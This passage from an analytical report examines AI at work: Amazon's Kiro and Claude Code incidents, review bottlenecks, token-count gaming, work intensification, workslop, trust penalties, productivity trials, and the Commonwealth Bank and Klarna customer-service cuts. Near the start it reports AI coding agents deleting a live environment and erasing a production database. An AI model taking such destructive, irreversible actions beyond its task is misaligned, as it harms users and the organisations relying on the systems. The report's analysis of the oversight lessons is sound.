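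Model safety testing might not have caught this, because the agent apparently had permission to delete the environment. Whether deletion was reasonable depended on facts about the workplace, such as whether customers were using that environment.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar case. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the agent erased the live site, including years of course data, when it should only have removed duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

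After the December incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. For some jobs, asking a person to approve risky steps adds little work. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the Kiro team. Of its tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can hold back the rest for approval, which means at most 31 approvals per 1,000 calls. An agent that changes software would need many more, and engineers who approve requests all day may stop reading them.

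### The March outages

In early March 2026 Amazon's online shop failed several times. Shoppers saw wrong delivery times on 2 March, and the shop had an outage on 5 March. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in the first incident and another 6.3 million in the second. The 5 March outage lasted six hours and locked shoppers out of the checkout, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

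Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the shop's technology, devoted part of a weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the failures. An internal document prepared for the meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" going back to the third quarter of 2025. The reference to AI was deleted before the meeting, and the Financial Times says it saw both versions. CNBC reported that Treadwell had acknowledged in a note that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully in place.

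In its second rebuttal, Amazon says only one of the outages discussed at the meeting involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". NDTV cites a Business Insider report that links one outage to Q, another of Amazon's AI assistants, and this may be the same incident. Amazon does not identify the outage, so its statement doesn't establish whether AI had anything to do with the 6.3 million orders.

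Amazon's statement could be accurate even if the original document was right about the earlier incidents. Amazon's count covers outages from about one week, whereas the deleted reference concerned a pattern over several months. An engineer can also make an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code, by following an AI tool's bad advice by hand. It is also possible that whoever drafted the document blamed AI on weak evidence and a colleague corrected it. Deciding between these explanations would require a list of the earlier incidents and their causes.

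What Amazon did next is also disputed. The Financial Times reported, citing an email by Treadwell, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a rule (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*), but Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary for business leaders, repeats the claim as fact.

Press reports based on internal documents describe a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document each change, get two reviews of it and pass automated checks. These rules seem to have applied to all changes, so Amazon could have tightened its reviews considerably without a rule specific to AI. Another possibility is that the newspaper described a plan that Treadwell later dropped.

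The reset suggests that managers saw a problem with how Amazon controlled changes in general. Press coverage excerpted in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* attributes some failures to a missing or bypassed requirement for two people to authorise a change. Staff cuts may also have contributed. Amazon laid off roughly 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. The incidents became more frequent while Amazon was pushing AI use, but nothing published separates the effect of AI from these other causes.

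### More changes than reviewers can read

Software companies normally require a second developer to review each change before it reaches customers. This is human oversight of a traditional kind, and it depends on reviewers having enough time. Suppose developers at an invented company submit 200 changes a week and 5% contain a fault. Reviewers read them all and catch 80% of the 10 faults, so 2 get through. With AI, the developers submit 500 changes, still with a 5% fault rate, but the reviewers have time to read only 250. The formula from the document-drafting example gives:

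faults that get through = 500 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 15

The company now makes 2.5 times as many changes and lets through 7.5 times as many faults, even though AI-assisted changes are no worse than the old ones. Automated tests would catch some of the 15 faults, reviewers could read the riskiest changes first, and AI can do some of the reviewing. But requiring two people to read every change makes the shortage of reviewers worse unless the company hires more of them or accepts fewer changes. Amazon's reset, which Treadwell called "controlled friction", probably worked partly by slowing developers down.

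Evidence that this happened at Amazon is thin. One anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people relied on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". Nolan also cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that correcting AI output took up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. If the same was true of senior engineers at Amazon, the disputed sign-off rule would have added to the work of people who were already the bottleneck.

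The best account of how reviewers behave comes from Meta's WhatsApp. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 months of using an AI system that writes code changes for human review. WhatsApp's engineers accepted more than 3,000 of them. Some reviewers assumed they had no liability for AI-written changes and approved them as routine edits that would not affect how the program behaved, even when the attached summary showed that they would. Others assumed they would be fully liable for any problems, which gave them a reason to avoid complicated changes, where an expert's opinion is most useful.

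Mao and colleagues think clear responsibility helps. When a dedicated team reviewed AI-written fixes for one kind of problem, the acceptance rate was 83%. It was 31% for another kind, where the system sent fixes to whichever engineers owned the code. The comparison is limited because the fixes were of different types and in different programming languages, and many in the second group failed because people ignored them, not because they judged them to be bad. The 83% also leaves out every fix that a reviewer edited. Of all 632 fixes in the first group, reviewers accepted 252 unchanged, edited 312 and abandoned 68. These figures are some evidence that the dedicated team was reading what it approved, but acceptance does not measure whether the code was good.

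The paper also mentions "equivalent bug rates" in AI-generated and human-written code, but Mao and colleagues give no figures and don't explain how they counted bugs. Many of the changes were small, repetitive fixes, which an AI system should do well. CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review software, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects in 2025 and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. Models have improved a great deal since then, and CodeRabbit benefits commercially from worries about AI code, so neither result settles how current tools compare with people. Equal bug rates would not rule out more outages either, as the invented company shows.

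An accuracy score for the coding tool would not reliably show whether its code would pass human review. Nolan cites a study by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test. A test score also cannot show how many changes a particular company's reviewers have time to read.

Amazon has continued to increase its use of coding agents. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that thousands of agents wrote every line of a product that Amazon released in November. The product imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. This is presumably a good job for agents, because engineers can automatically compare the imitation with the real service, and a fault in it is unlikely to disrupt Amazon's online store.

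### Running up tokens

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that some Amazon employees were giving AI agents needless tasks to raise their token counts. They used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents that can start code deployments, sort email and work with apps such as Slack. One employee said there was "so much pressure to use these tools". Amazon had told staff that it did not use token counts in performance reviews, but another employee said "managers are looking at it".

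Other reporting supports the story. Several employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb a leaderboard, one of them after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. The employees are all anonymous, and nobody has published an estimate of how many people cheated or what it cost.

Amazon closed the leaderboard, KiroRank, on 29 May. It announced internally that KiroRank had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. The company told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank was an employee-built trial version that only some staff used. It also said it tracks tokens to understand cost and efficiency, and discourages using them to judge developers' productivity. Treadwell told employees the ranking had been created with "good intentions", according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*.

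Before anyone ranked developers by token count, a high count was probably a reasonable sign that a developer had found a use for AI. Once there was a ranking, a developer could get the same count by having an agent summarise the same documents all night, and managers could no longer tell useful work from waste by looking at the count. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and something similar happened to tailored application letters when they became easy to write. The 80% target was less harmful in this respect, because a developer could meet it by asking one trivial question a week and had no reason to ask more.

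Setting some usage target may be justified. Gil Luria, a technology analyst quoted in Roytburg (2026), *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, says most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive, although he worried about Amazon's. A temporary target might get sceptical developers past the first few frustrating weeks. Amazon staff started gaming the target when they believed that more use would always look better. No report links their needless tasks to an outage, but it is risky to run an agent that can start deployments just to raise usage figures.

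Meta had a similar leaderboard, also built by an employee, called "Claudeonomics". It ranked about 85,000 workers, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. It came down after press coverage. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy spending on tokens, saying his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on them and was five to ten times more productive. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were all capping employees' AI use by June.

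Amazon reportedly replaced token counts with "normalised deployments", a measure based on how much software developers release, though LatestLY's *Amazon AI Leaderboard Shut Down* gives few details. Developers could raise a simple count of releases by splitting one change into several, which would also give reviewers more to approve. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November Amazon revised its role guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over AI use. Customer results are closer to what the company originally wanted from AI, but they are much harder to measure than tokens.

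### "User error" and "AI error"

Amazon's summary of the December incident was "user error, not AI error". If the press account of Kiro's actions is right, both descriptions can be true, because the interruption had several causes and removing any one of them would probably have prevented it:

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The engineer's role allowed the deletion | Narrower permissions |
| Nobody stopped the deletion | A second person's approval for risky changes to live systems |
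| Kiro's solution was to delete the environment | Changes to the tool, and tests of how it handles live systems |

"User error" covers the first two rows of the table and "AI error" the third. A company that accepts only "user error" may fix the role but not the tool, so the agent could make the same choice wherever another role is too broad. If the company blames only the AI, it may replace the tool without fixing the role, which would still let a tired engineer or an ordinary script delete the environment. Pressure to use AI might also belong in the table, but there is no evidence that the usage target influenced the engineer in December.

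Amazon argues that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. This is clearly right about the permissions, and mandatory peer review is a sensible remedy whether a person or a tool makes the change. But the argument is less convincing as a reason to leave Kiro out of the explanation. Judging Kiro's part would require knowing how often an engineer with the same role and the same fault to fix would have deleted the environment by hand, and Amazon has not given a figure.

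Both sides have reasons to prefer their own label, since Amazon sells Kiro to other companies and a newspaper gets more attention for a rogue AI than for a badly configured role. Mao and colleagues noticed a related bias among engineers at WhatsApp, who put human mistakes down to individual circumstances but treated an AI mistake as a failure of the whole approach. This may be unfair to AI, but it has some basis. Thousands of engineers can use the same model, so the same flaw may recur in many teams, much as a flaw in a shared hiring model can affect applicants to many employers.

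The March wiki incident is just as hard to label because somebody had left the page out of date, the AI tool gave wrong advice based on it, and an engineer followed that advice. An engineer who had opened the page might have noticed its age, but the tool's answer may not have included a date. The West Midlands commanders similarly saw a football result without its source. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance after the incident.

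The label also affects what a company learns later. If investigators file every such case under user error, a manager deciding how much freedom to give an agent will find no record of agents causing trouble. Mao and colleagues recommend tracking which changes came from AI so that engineers can trace incidents quickly. If Amazon kept such records and also noted when engineers acted on AI advice, it could compare how often AI-assisted and other changes lead to outages without first deciding whose error each outage was.

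## A US technology company where AI tools increased the workload

Employees with broad access to AI tools at a US technology company of about 200 people took on extra work in 2025, often without being asked. Amazon, by contrast, set a target for AI use and tracked its developers. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the smaller company from April to December 2025.

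They used ethnography, which means spending long periods among the people being studied. Ye told Laura Counts, of the university's business school, that she attended meetings, joined everyday conversations and had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI would add to work or reduce it. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports two days a week on site and about forty interviews. Ye asked interviewees what they now attempted that they would not have tried before, and how they felt at the end of the day.

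### How the work grew

The extra work included tasks that other people used to do and tasks that nobody would have attempted before. For example, a designer who used to ask an engineer for a small product change might now have a chatbot write the code. The engineer may still have to check it, so the designer's new task only partly reduces the engineer's work.

People also worked during breaks, sending prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening when an idea came to them. Typing a prompt takes seconds and may hardly feel like work, but somebody has to read the answer, which may well lead to another prompt.

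Employees also kept several tasks going at once, for example by running AI agents during meetings. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' description of employees reviving "long-deferred tasks" because AI could handle them in the background. Working this way meant constantly switching between tasks and checking the AI's output. Willison, a software developer, recognised the pattern from his own work. He gets a lot done on two or three projects in parallel, but after an hour or two his mental energy for the day is almost gone.

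Ye was most surprised by how differently people described the same work at different moments. While they were prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and new abilities. When they looked back over a longer period, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. A company that surveys staff just after they have used a tool could therefore get much more positive answers than one that surveys them at the end of the month.

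### How extra effort becomes the standard

Ye describes a cycle in which AI lets people do more, and their higher output raises expectations, which push them to do more again. For example, an employee finishes a three-day report in one day, partly because the tool is fast and partly because she is enjoying herself and works through the evening. Her manager sees only the delivery date and allows one day for the next report. That report is harder and AI helps less with it, so she has to work another evening. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for this pattern, in which people who beat a target get a higher one. It can happen without any manager intending to lengthen the working day.

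Ye warns that constant switching and too little rest can impair judgement and increase errors, and that employers may struggle to tell real productivity gains from an unsustainable pace. The researchers observed people taking on more work but have not published measurements of errors, burnout or hours.

The study is also limited because it covers one company, in an industry where people tend to like new tools, and has no comparison group without AI. A deadline, a hiring freeze or a new product could also have made people busier during those eight months. Ye and Ranganathan call the research "in-progress". It is good evidence that AI can intensify work in these ways, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

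They recommend that companies develop an "AI practice", with pauses before major decisions, fewer interruptions from AI output and protected time for conversation. This would probably do more to reduce task-switching than to change expectations about speed, since the employee in the example would still have one day for her report. The company's tools could have passed all four standard checks, because none of them measures how long or how hard employees work.

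### Workslop and the recipient's time

Extra output also makes work for whoever receives it. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward, so the recipient has to fix it, redo it or ask what it means. The term comes from Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, an online coaching platform (MacLellan, 2025).

Their 2025 survey covered 1,150 full-time US desk workers. Of these, 40% had received workslop in the past month, according to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*. Each incident took an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with, and BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* puts the monthly cost at $186 per affected employee. For a company of 10,000 people, the annual cost is:

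10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12 = $8.9 million

BetterUp rounds this to $9 million. The calculation is correct, but the inputs are weak. Respondents had to remember how long they had spent on each incident, and judge whether a colleague's work was poor and whether AI had produced it. People also sent each other bad reports before chatbots existed, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison. BetterUp sells services to employers with unhappy teams, so it benefits if the problem looks large. However, 53% admitted sending workslop at least some of the time, which is harder to dismiss because people have little reason to exaggerate it.

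The $9 million is also a gross cost, which leaves out any time the senders saved. Suppose an employee uses AI to write a report in one hour instead of three, and five colleagues each need an extra half hour to work out what it means:

net time saved = time the sender saves − recipients × extra time each spends = 2 − 5 × 0.5 = −0.5 hours

The sender can truthfully say that AI saved two hours, even though the company lost half an hour overall. If the colleagues each needed only 20 extra minutes, the company would save 20 minutes overall.

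The survey's figures don't show that AI wastes time overall. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents estimated 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. If each piece of workslop takes one recipient 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with, recipients lose an average of about 18 minutes per document received. AI could make up for that by saving senders 18 minutes on every document, or 36 minutes each on half of them. If each document went to several recipients, AI would have to save senders much more time.

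On the sender's side, workers in a 2026 survey by the research organisation Epoch AI said they kept about two-thirds of AI outputs with minor edits at most, and substantially reworked or redid only 5%. Most of the output may have been good, or people may have been passing it on without much thought. Epoch AI warns that editing is not a direct measure of quality, and it found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and how much time they said they saved. A better study would have recipients log the time they spend on documents without knowing which ones AI helped to write.

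Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes the head of a recruiting company who banned AI-written messages between colleagues after receiving a large number of them.

### The trust penalty

Employees can lose their manager's trust by using AI even if the manager never sees bad work. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker tested this in six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. In the first, 392 managers played a game for real money (Dolan, 2026, *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*).

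Each manager was paired with a worker who had written a social media post and reported how many minutes it took. The manager saw whether detection software had classed the post as the worker's own writing, AI-generated or plagiarised, but did not see the post itself. The manager then chose whether to accept the reported time or pay to check it. The manager earned $1.50 for accepting an honest report, nothing for accepting an exaggerated one, and $1.00 for checking either kind.

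The predicted probability that managers would accept the report was 68% when the worker had written the post, 24% when AI had written it, and 11% when the worker had plagiarised it. Managers also gave AI users lower scores on ordinary survey questions about trust.

The game probably makes the loss of trust look larger than it is. A manager who cares only about the money should accept a report if the chance that it is honest exceeds two-thirds, because 2/3 × $1.50 = $1.00. If managers thought 70% of the people who wrote their own posts were honest and 60% of the AI users were, they could accept nearly every report from the first group and hardly any from the second. Because a chatbot can write a post in seconds, managers may also have suspected AI users of exaggerating. But this explains less of the later field study, in which academic supervisors assessed real work by their graduate students.

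The penalty remained when supervisors used AI themselves and when the task was unimportant. Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, reports that it also appeared where the organisation only permitted AI. When the organisation explicitly encouraged AI, the penalty shrank and was no longer statistically significant, though it may not have disappeared. Tangermann writes that the penalty holds even in workplaces that encourage AI, but the two fuller accounts contradict this.

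Employees judge their managers similarly. In a study described in Digital Watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI*, 83% of respondents considered managers sincere when AI had helped a little with their emails, compared with 40% when it had helped a lot.

Disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person disclosing it across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, summarised in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use, so disclosure is still safer for anyone likely to be found out. Employees who don't expect to be found out have a reason to keep quiet, and USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* reports that mistrust of the organisation also discourages disclosure. This may partly explain why so much AI use goes unrecorded, as it did at West Midlands Police.

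Relations between colleagues may suffer as well. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) cites an October survey by the BetterUp and Stanford team of more than a thousand desk workers. Trust and coordination were at least 20% lower where people turned to AI instead of a teammate. It is hard to tell from a survey whether the AI use or the low trust came first, since people who already distrust their colleagues have a good reason to ask a chatbot instead.

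### Why people misjudge the time they save

Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that some employees in other workplaces overstate AI's benefits to their managers, even when the tools slow them down. Because some staff hide their AI use and others exaggerate its benefits, a company that asks employees how much time AI saves will get unreliable answers.

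Honest answers can also be wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 coding tasks, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026), but they took 19% longer with it. The slowdown no longer applies, since coding tools have improved enormously, but the gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

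METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results alongside the earlier one:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

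METR thinks the late-2025 figures understate the benefit of AI. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had chosen not to submit some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do such tasks. Studies like this one and the Polish colonoscopy study become very difficult to run when people refuse to work without AI.

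Another difficulty is that people do different work once they have AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of US workers had used AI on the job. Among those who had used it in the past week, a quarter said they would have needed less than one extra hour without it, and 31% said one to two.

Suppose an employee used to work 40 hours a week. With AI she does the same work in 34 hours, then takes on new tasks that take 8 hours with AI and would have taken 20 without it. She now works 42 hours. Her current workload would take 60 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say that AI saves her 18 hours a week, even though she works two hours longer than before.

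Whether the company gains depends on what the new tasks are worth. In a spring 2026 survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't important to the project. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) cautions against assuming that the time people save on chatbot queries is typical of the rest of their work.

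Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Evidence that AI saves time without adding hours

The strongest evidence against the Berkeley findings is a randomised experiment with about 7,000 office workers at 66 companies, published in 2025 by the economist Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft. Those who used Microsoft's AI assistant spent about two hours less on email each week and also worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or type of tasks people did.

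This contradicts the idea that AI generally spreads work into the evening. Microsoft sells the assistant, but random assignment and computer records protect against wishful thinking much better than a survey. The experiment could still have missed the cycle Ye describes, because it gave the assistant to selected individuals for six months, so managers had little reason to shorten deadlines for everybody. At the Berkeley company, nearly everyone could use AI, and some employees ran several agents at once, which an email assistant does not encourage.

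In a Danish study covering whole workplaces, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official employment records. Workers reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time on average, but their recorded hours and pay hardly changed during the first two years of chatbots, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. Employment records may not capture work such as a prompt that a salaried employee sends over lunch, and the data are from before coding agents came into wide use.

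## Customer service: job cuts based on what a chatbot was expected to handle

Employees' own estimates of the time AI saves them are an unreliable basis for cutting jobs. A call centre's phone system can count the calls a chatbot handles, but that count doesn't measure how much work the chatbot removes. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's biggest lender, announced job cuts after introducing a bot in 2025 and withdrew them within weeks. The Swedish payments company Klarna relied on a chatbot for longer before it started recruiting people again.

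### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In June 2025 the bank put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bot works out what callers want and passes them to a specialist if needed, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In late July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, called this the first example of jobs lost as a direct result of AI. The union counted 90 cuts in that round but did not attribute the other 45 to the bot.

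The bank justified the cuts by saying the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) treats this as a forecast, while American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* and the Finance Sector Union treat it as a reduction that had already happened. In *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, the union complains that the bank gave no evidence for the figure and would not explain how it had chosen which roles to cut.

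Even if the figure was right, 2,000 calls is not much work for 45 people. A full-time role at the bank is 38 hours a week, so:

paid time per call removed = 45 × 38 hours ÷ 2,000 = 0.855 hours, or about 51 minutes

Staff also take breaks and wait for calls, but the bot was meant to handle simple queries, which should take far less time than that. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing these roles, and not all of the 45 people spent their days on the phone. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years, most recently wrote scripts and procedures for its messaging system. She was excited about the chatbot she was helping to build and never thought it could replace her.

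Staff told the union that calls were going up. The bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Under Australian law a redundancy is generally genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, so a rise in calls was a serious problem for the bank.

The bank reversed the job cuts in August, a few days before the next hearing. In iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, a spokesperson said the bank's initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank apologised and let the 45 workers choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, managers admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would last for several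 months. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), a summary of reporting by the *Australian Financial Review*, also reports that the bank conceded workloads had risen.

The bot could have been saving work even as the total number of calls grew. If customers wanted to make 3,000 more calls a week than before and the bot dealt with 2,000 of them, staff would still have had 1,000 extra calls to answer. The union called the bank's claim about falling volumes "an outright lie", but in this case the bank's mistake would have been to subtract the bot's calls from last season's demand, when demand had since grown.

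The 45 roles cut were also under 2% of the bank's contact centre staff, which Information Age puts at about 2,400. An ordinary busy period could easily have outweighed any work the bot saved.

### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced much bigger savings. Its February 2024 press release, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, covers the first month of an assistant built with OpenAI. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". Customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and were as satisfied as with human agents. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement from the assistant, and that its apparent success had changed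 how the company hired.

Klarna's figure of 700 agents is more cautious than it looks. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for about 2,600 people. For 700 agents to handle them in a month, each conversation would have to take just under 3 minutes of staff time. That is believable, because the 11 minutes seems to be the customer's time, and an agent can handle several chats at once.

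The drop from 11 minutes to 2 is harder to interpret because the assistant probably got more than its share of easy questions, which human agents would also have answered faster than average. All these figures come from Klarna, which was reportedly considering a stock market listing and had an interest in looking efficient.

Klarna paused hiring for more than a year. According to Gizmodo, its workforce fell from 3,800 to 2,000, which its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed to "natural attrition", meaning that Klarna did not replace people who left. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that he told Bloomberg in May 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, in a pilot that it hoped would eventually replace a few thousand outsourced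 agents.

It is unclear how "lower quality" fits with the 2024 claim that customers were equally satisfied. Quality may have fallen later, or an average satisfaction score may have hidden poor service to a minority of customers with difficult problems. Siemiatkowski's admission is unusually frank, but it includes no measurement, so it is weak evidence of how much worse the service became.

Many headlines overstated the change by presenting it as Klarna giving up on AI. Siemiatkowski clarified his comments later in May, and March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, took him to mean a change of approach, not a retreat. In June he told a London audience that AI agents had helped reduce costs and that Klarna would also offer human service as a VIP option (Davis (2025), in *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*). Information Age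 described Klarna as rehiring staff it had replaced, which is hard to reconcile with a workforce that shrank by attrition. These statements are from mid-2025 and do not establish how Klarna divides the work between people and AI in 2026.

The bank told 45 identifiable people that it did not need them, and a union could challenge that claim within days. Klarna's workforce shrank as people left one at a time, so there was no single decision to contest, and about 15 months passed between the press release and Siemiatkowski's admission.

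### How a bot can answer 40% of contacts and save 14% of the work

The share of contacts a bot answers would equal the share of work it removes if every contact took the same time and no customer contacted the company again. Both companies' claims make it easy to treat the two shares as equal even when these conditions don't hold.

A hypothetical company has 50 customer service staff, who each spend 1,600 minutes a week dealing with customers. Together they handle 10,000 contacts a week. Half are simple and take 4 minutes each, and half are complicated and take 12, which adds up to 80,000 minutes. The company installs a bot that answers 4,000 of the simple contacts, but 600 of those customers then contact a person because the bot's answer did not solve their problem. These conversations take 8 minutes each, since the customer also has to explain what the bot said.

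share of staff time saved = (contacts answered × usual time − contacts that return × time each) ÷ total time

= (4,000 × 4 − 600 × 8) ÷ 80,000 = 14%

Losing experienced staff can shrink the saving further. If the people who leave are the ones colleagues used to ask for help, everyone else may take, say, 10% longer over each contact:

| | Staff minutes needed per week | Saving | Jobs the company can cut |
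|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bot | 80,000 | – | – |
| Bot answers 4,000 simple contacts | 64,000 | 20% | 10 |
| 600 of those customers return | 68,800 | 14% | 7 |
| Remaining staff take 10% longer | 75,680 | 5% | 2 |

Cutting 40% of the jobs removes 20 people. The remaining 30 can supply 48,000 minutes, but the work requires at least 68,800. Growth in demand can also use up the saving. With the bot in place and staff working at their old speed, a 16% rise in contacts would return the workload to almost exactly its original level.

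The times and the return rate are made up, and some real bots will do better. Klarna's reported 25% drop in repeat inquiries suggests that a bot can reduce follow-up contacts by solving problems properly the first time, whereas the example has 600 customers returning. The assumption that the remaining calls are harder has more support. One reason Commonwealth Bank gave for having the bot was that automating simple queries would let staff concentrate on complex ones "that need empathy and experience". But the bank has not published how long calls took before and after, and the error its managers reportedly admitted was about the number of calls.

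If a bot that sorts calls correctly identifies a caller's problem and transfers the call to a specialist, it has handled the call in one sense, but a person still has to deal with it. The bank's figure of 2,000 could therefore mean different things depending on how it counted transfers.

### How often companies reverse these cuts

The shortcut works much better when customers keep asking the same thing. The Canadian city of Kelowna used to pay staff overtime to answer thousands of calls after each snowfall about when a plough would reach the caller's street. It set up a voice chatbot to answer them using data from the ploughs. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Ryan Smith, who runs the city's planning and development division, described the effect on staff and customers as positive. Kelowna is not a company, it was assessing its own chatbot, and it cut overtime rather than permanent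 jobs. Still, the calls were nearly identical, so answering most of them probably did remove most of the work.

Companies that cut staff and maintain their service levels have little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to write about them. Commonwealth Bank's mistake became public because a union was already fighting the bank. ITPro describes the bank as one of many companies scrapping plans for automated customer support, but calculating how often companies reverse such job cuts would also require a count of the cuts that lasted.

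*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites an IBM survey which found that only one in four AI projects delivered its promised return. The survey does not measure how often companies reverse AI-related job cuts, because a disappointing project may not involve job cuts, and a company may keep a cut even when the project behind it disappoints. A study could measure this by following a sample of companies from the day they announced AI-related cuts, and recording whether they later refilled the jobs and what happened to waiting times and complaints.

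After backing down, Commonwealth Bank still cut jobs elsewhere. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that the bank is expected to have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of 2026. Australia's four biggest banks have cut or plan to cut about 6,000 since September 2025. These totals include cuts due to offshoring and other causes as well as AI, so it is hard to tell from them how many were based on an estimate of what a bot can do. In November a parliamentary committee called in the four banks' bosses for questioning. Its chair, Ed Husic, wondered beforehand whether directors' insurance would cover boards that adopted AI and "didn't think through the consequences".

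### Who checks the staffing estimate

None of the standard checks covers a decision like the bank's job cuts, because managers make it after the tool is approved. Even if the voice bot identified every caller's problem correctly and complied with privacy law, the bank could still misjudge how many staff it needed. Staff who take the calls a bot cannot handle are also part of its human oversight, so cutting their jobs can weaken a safeguard the approval depended on.

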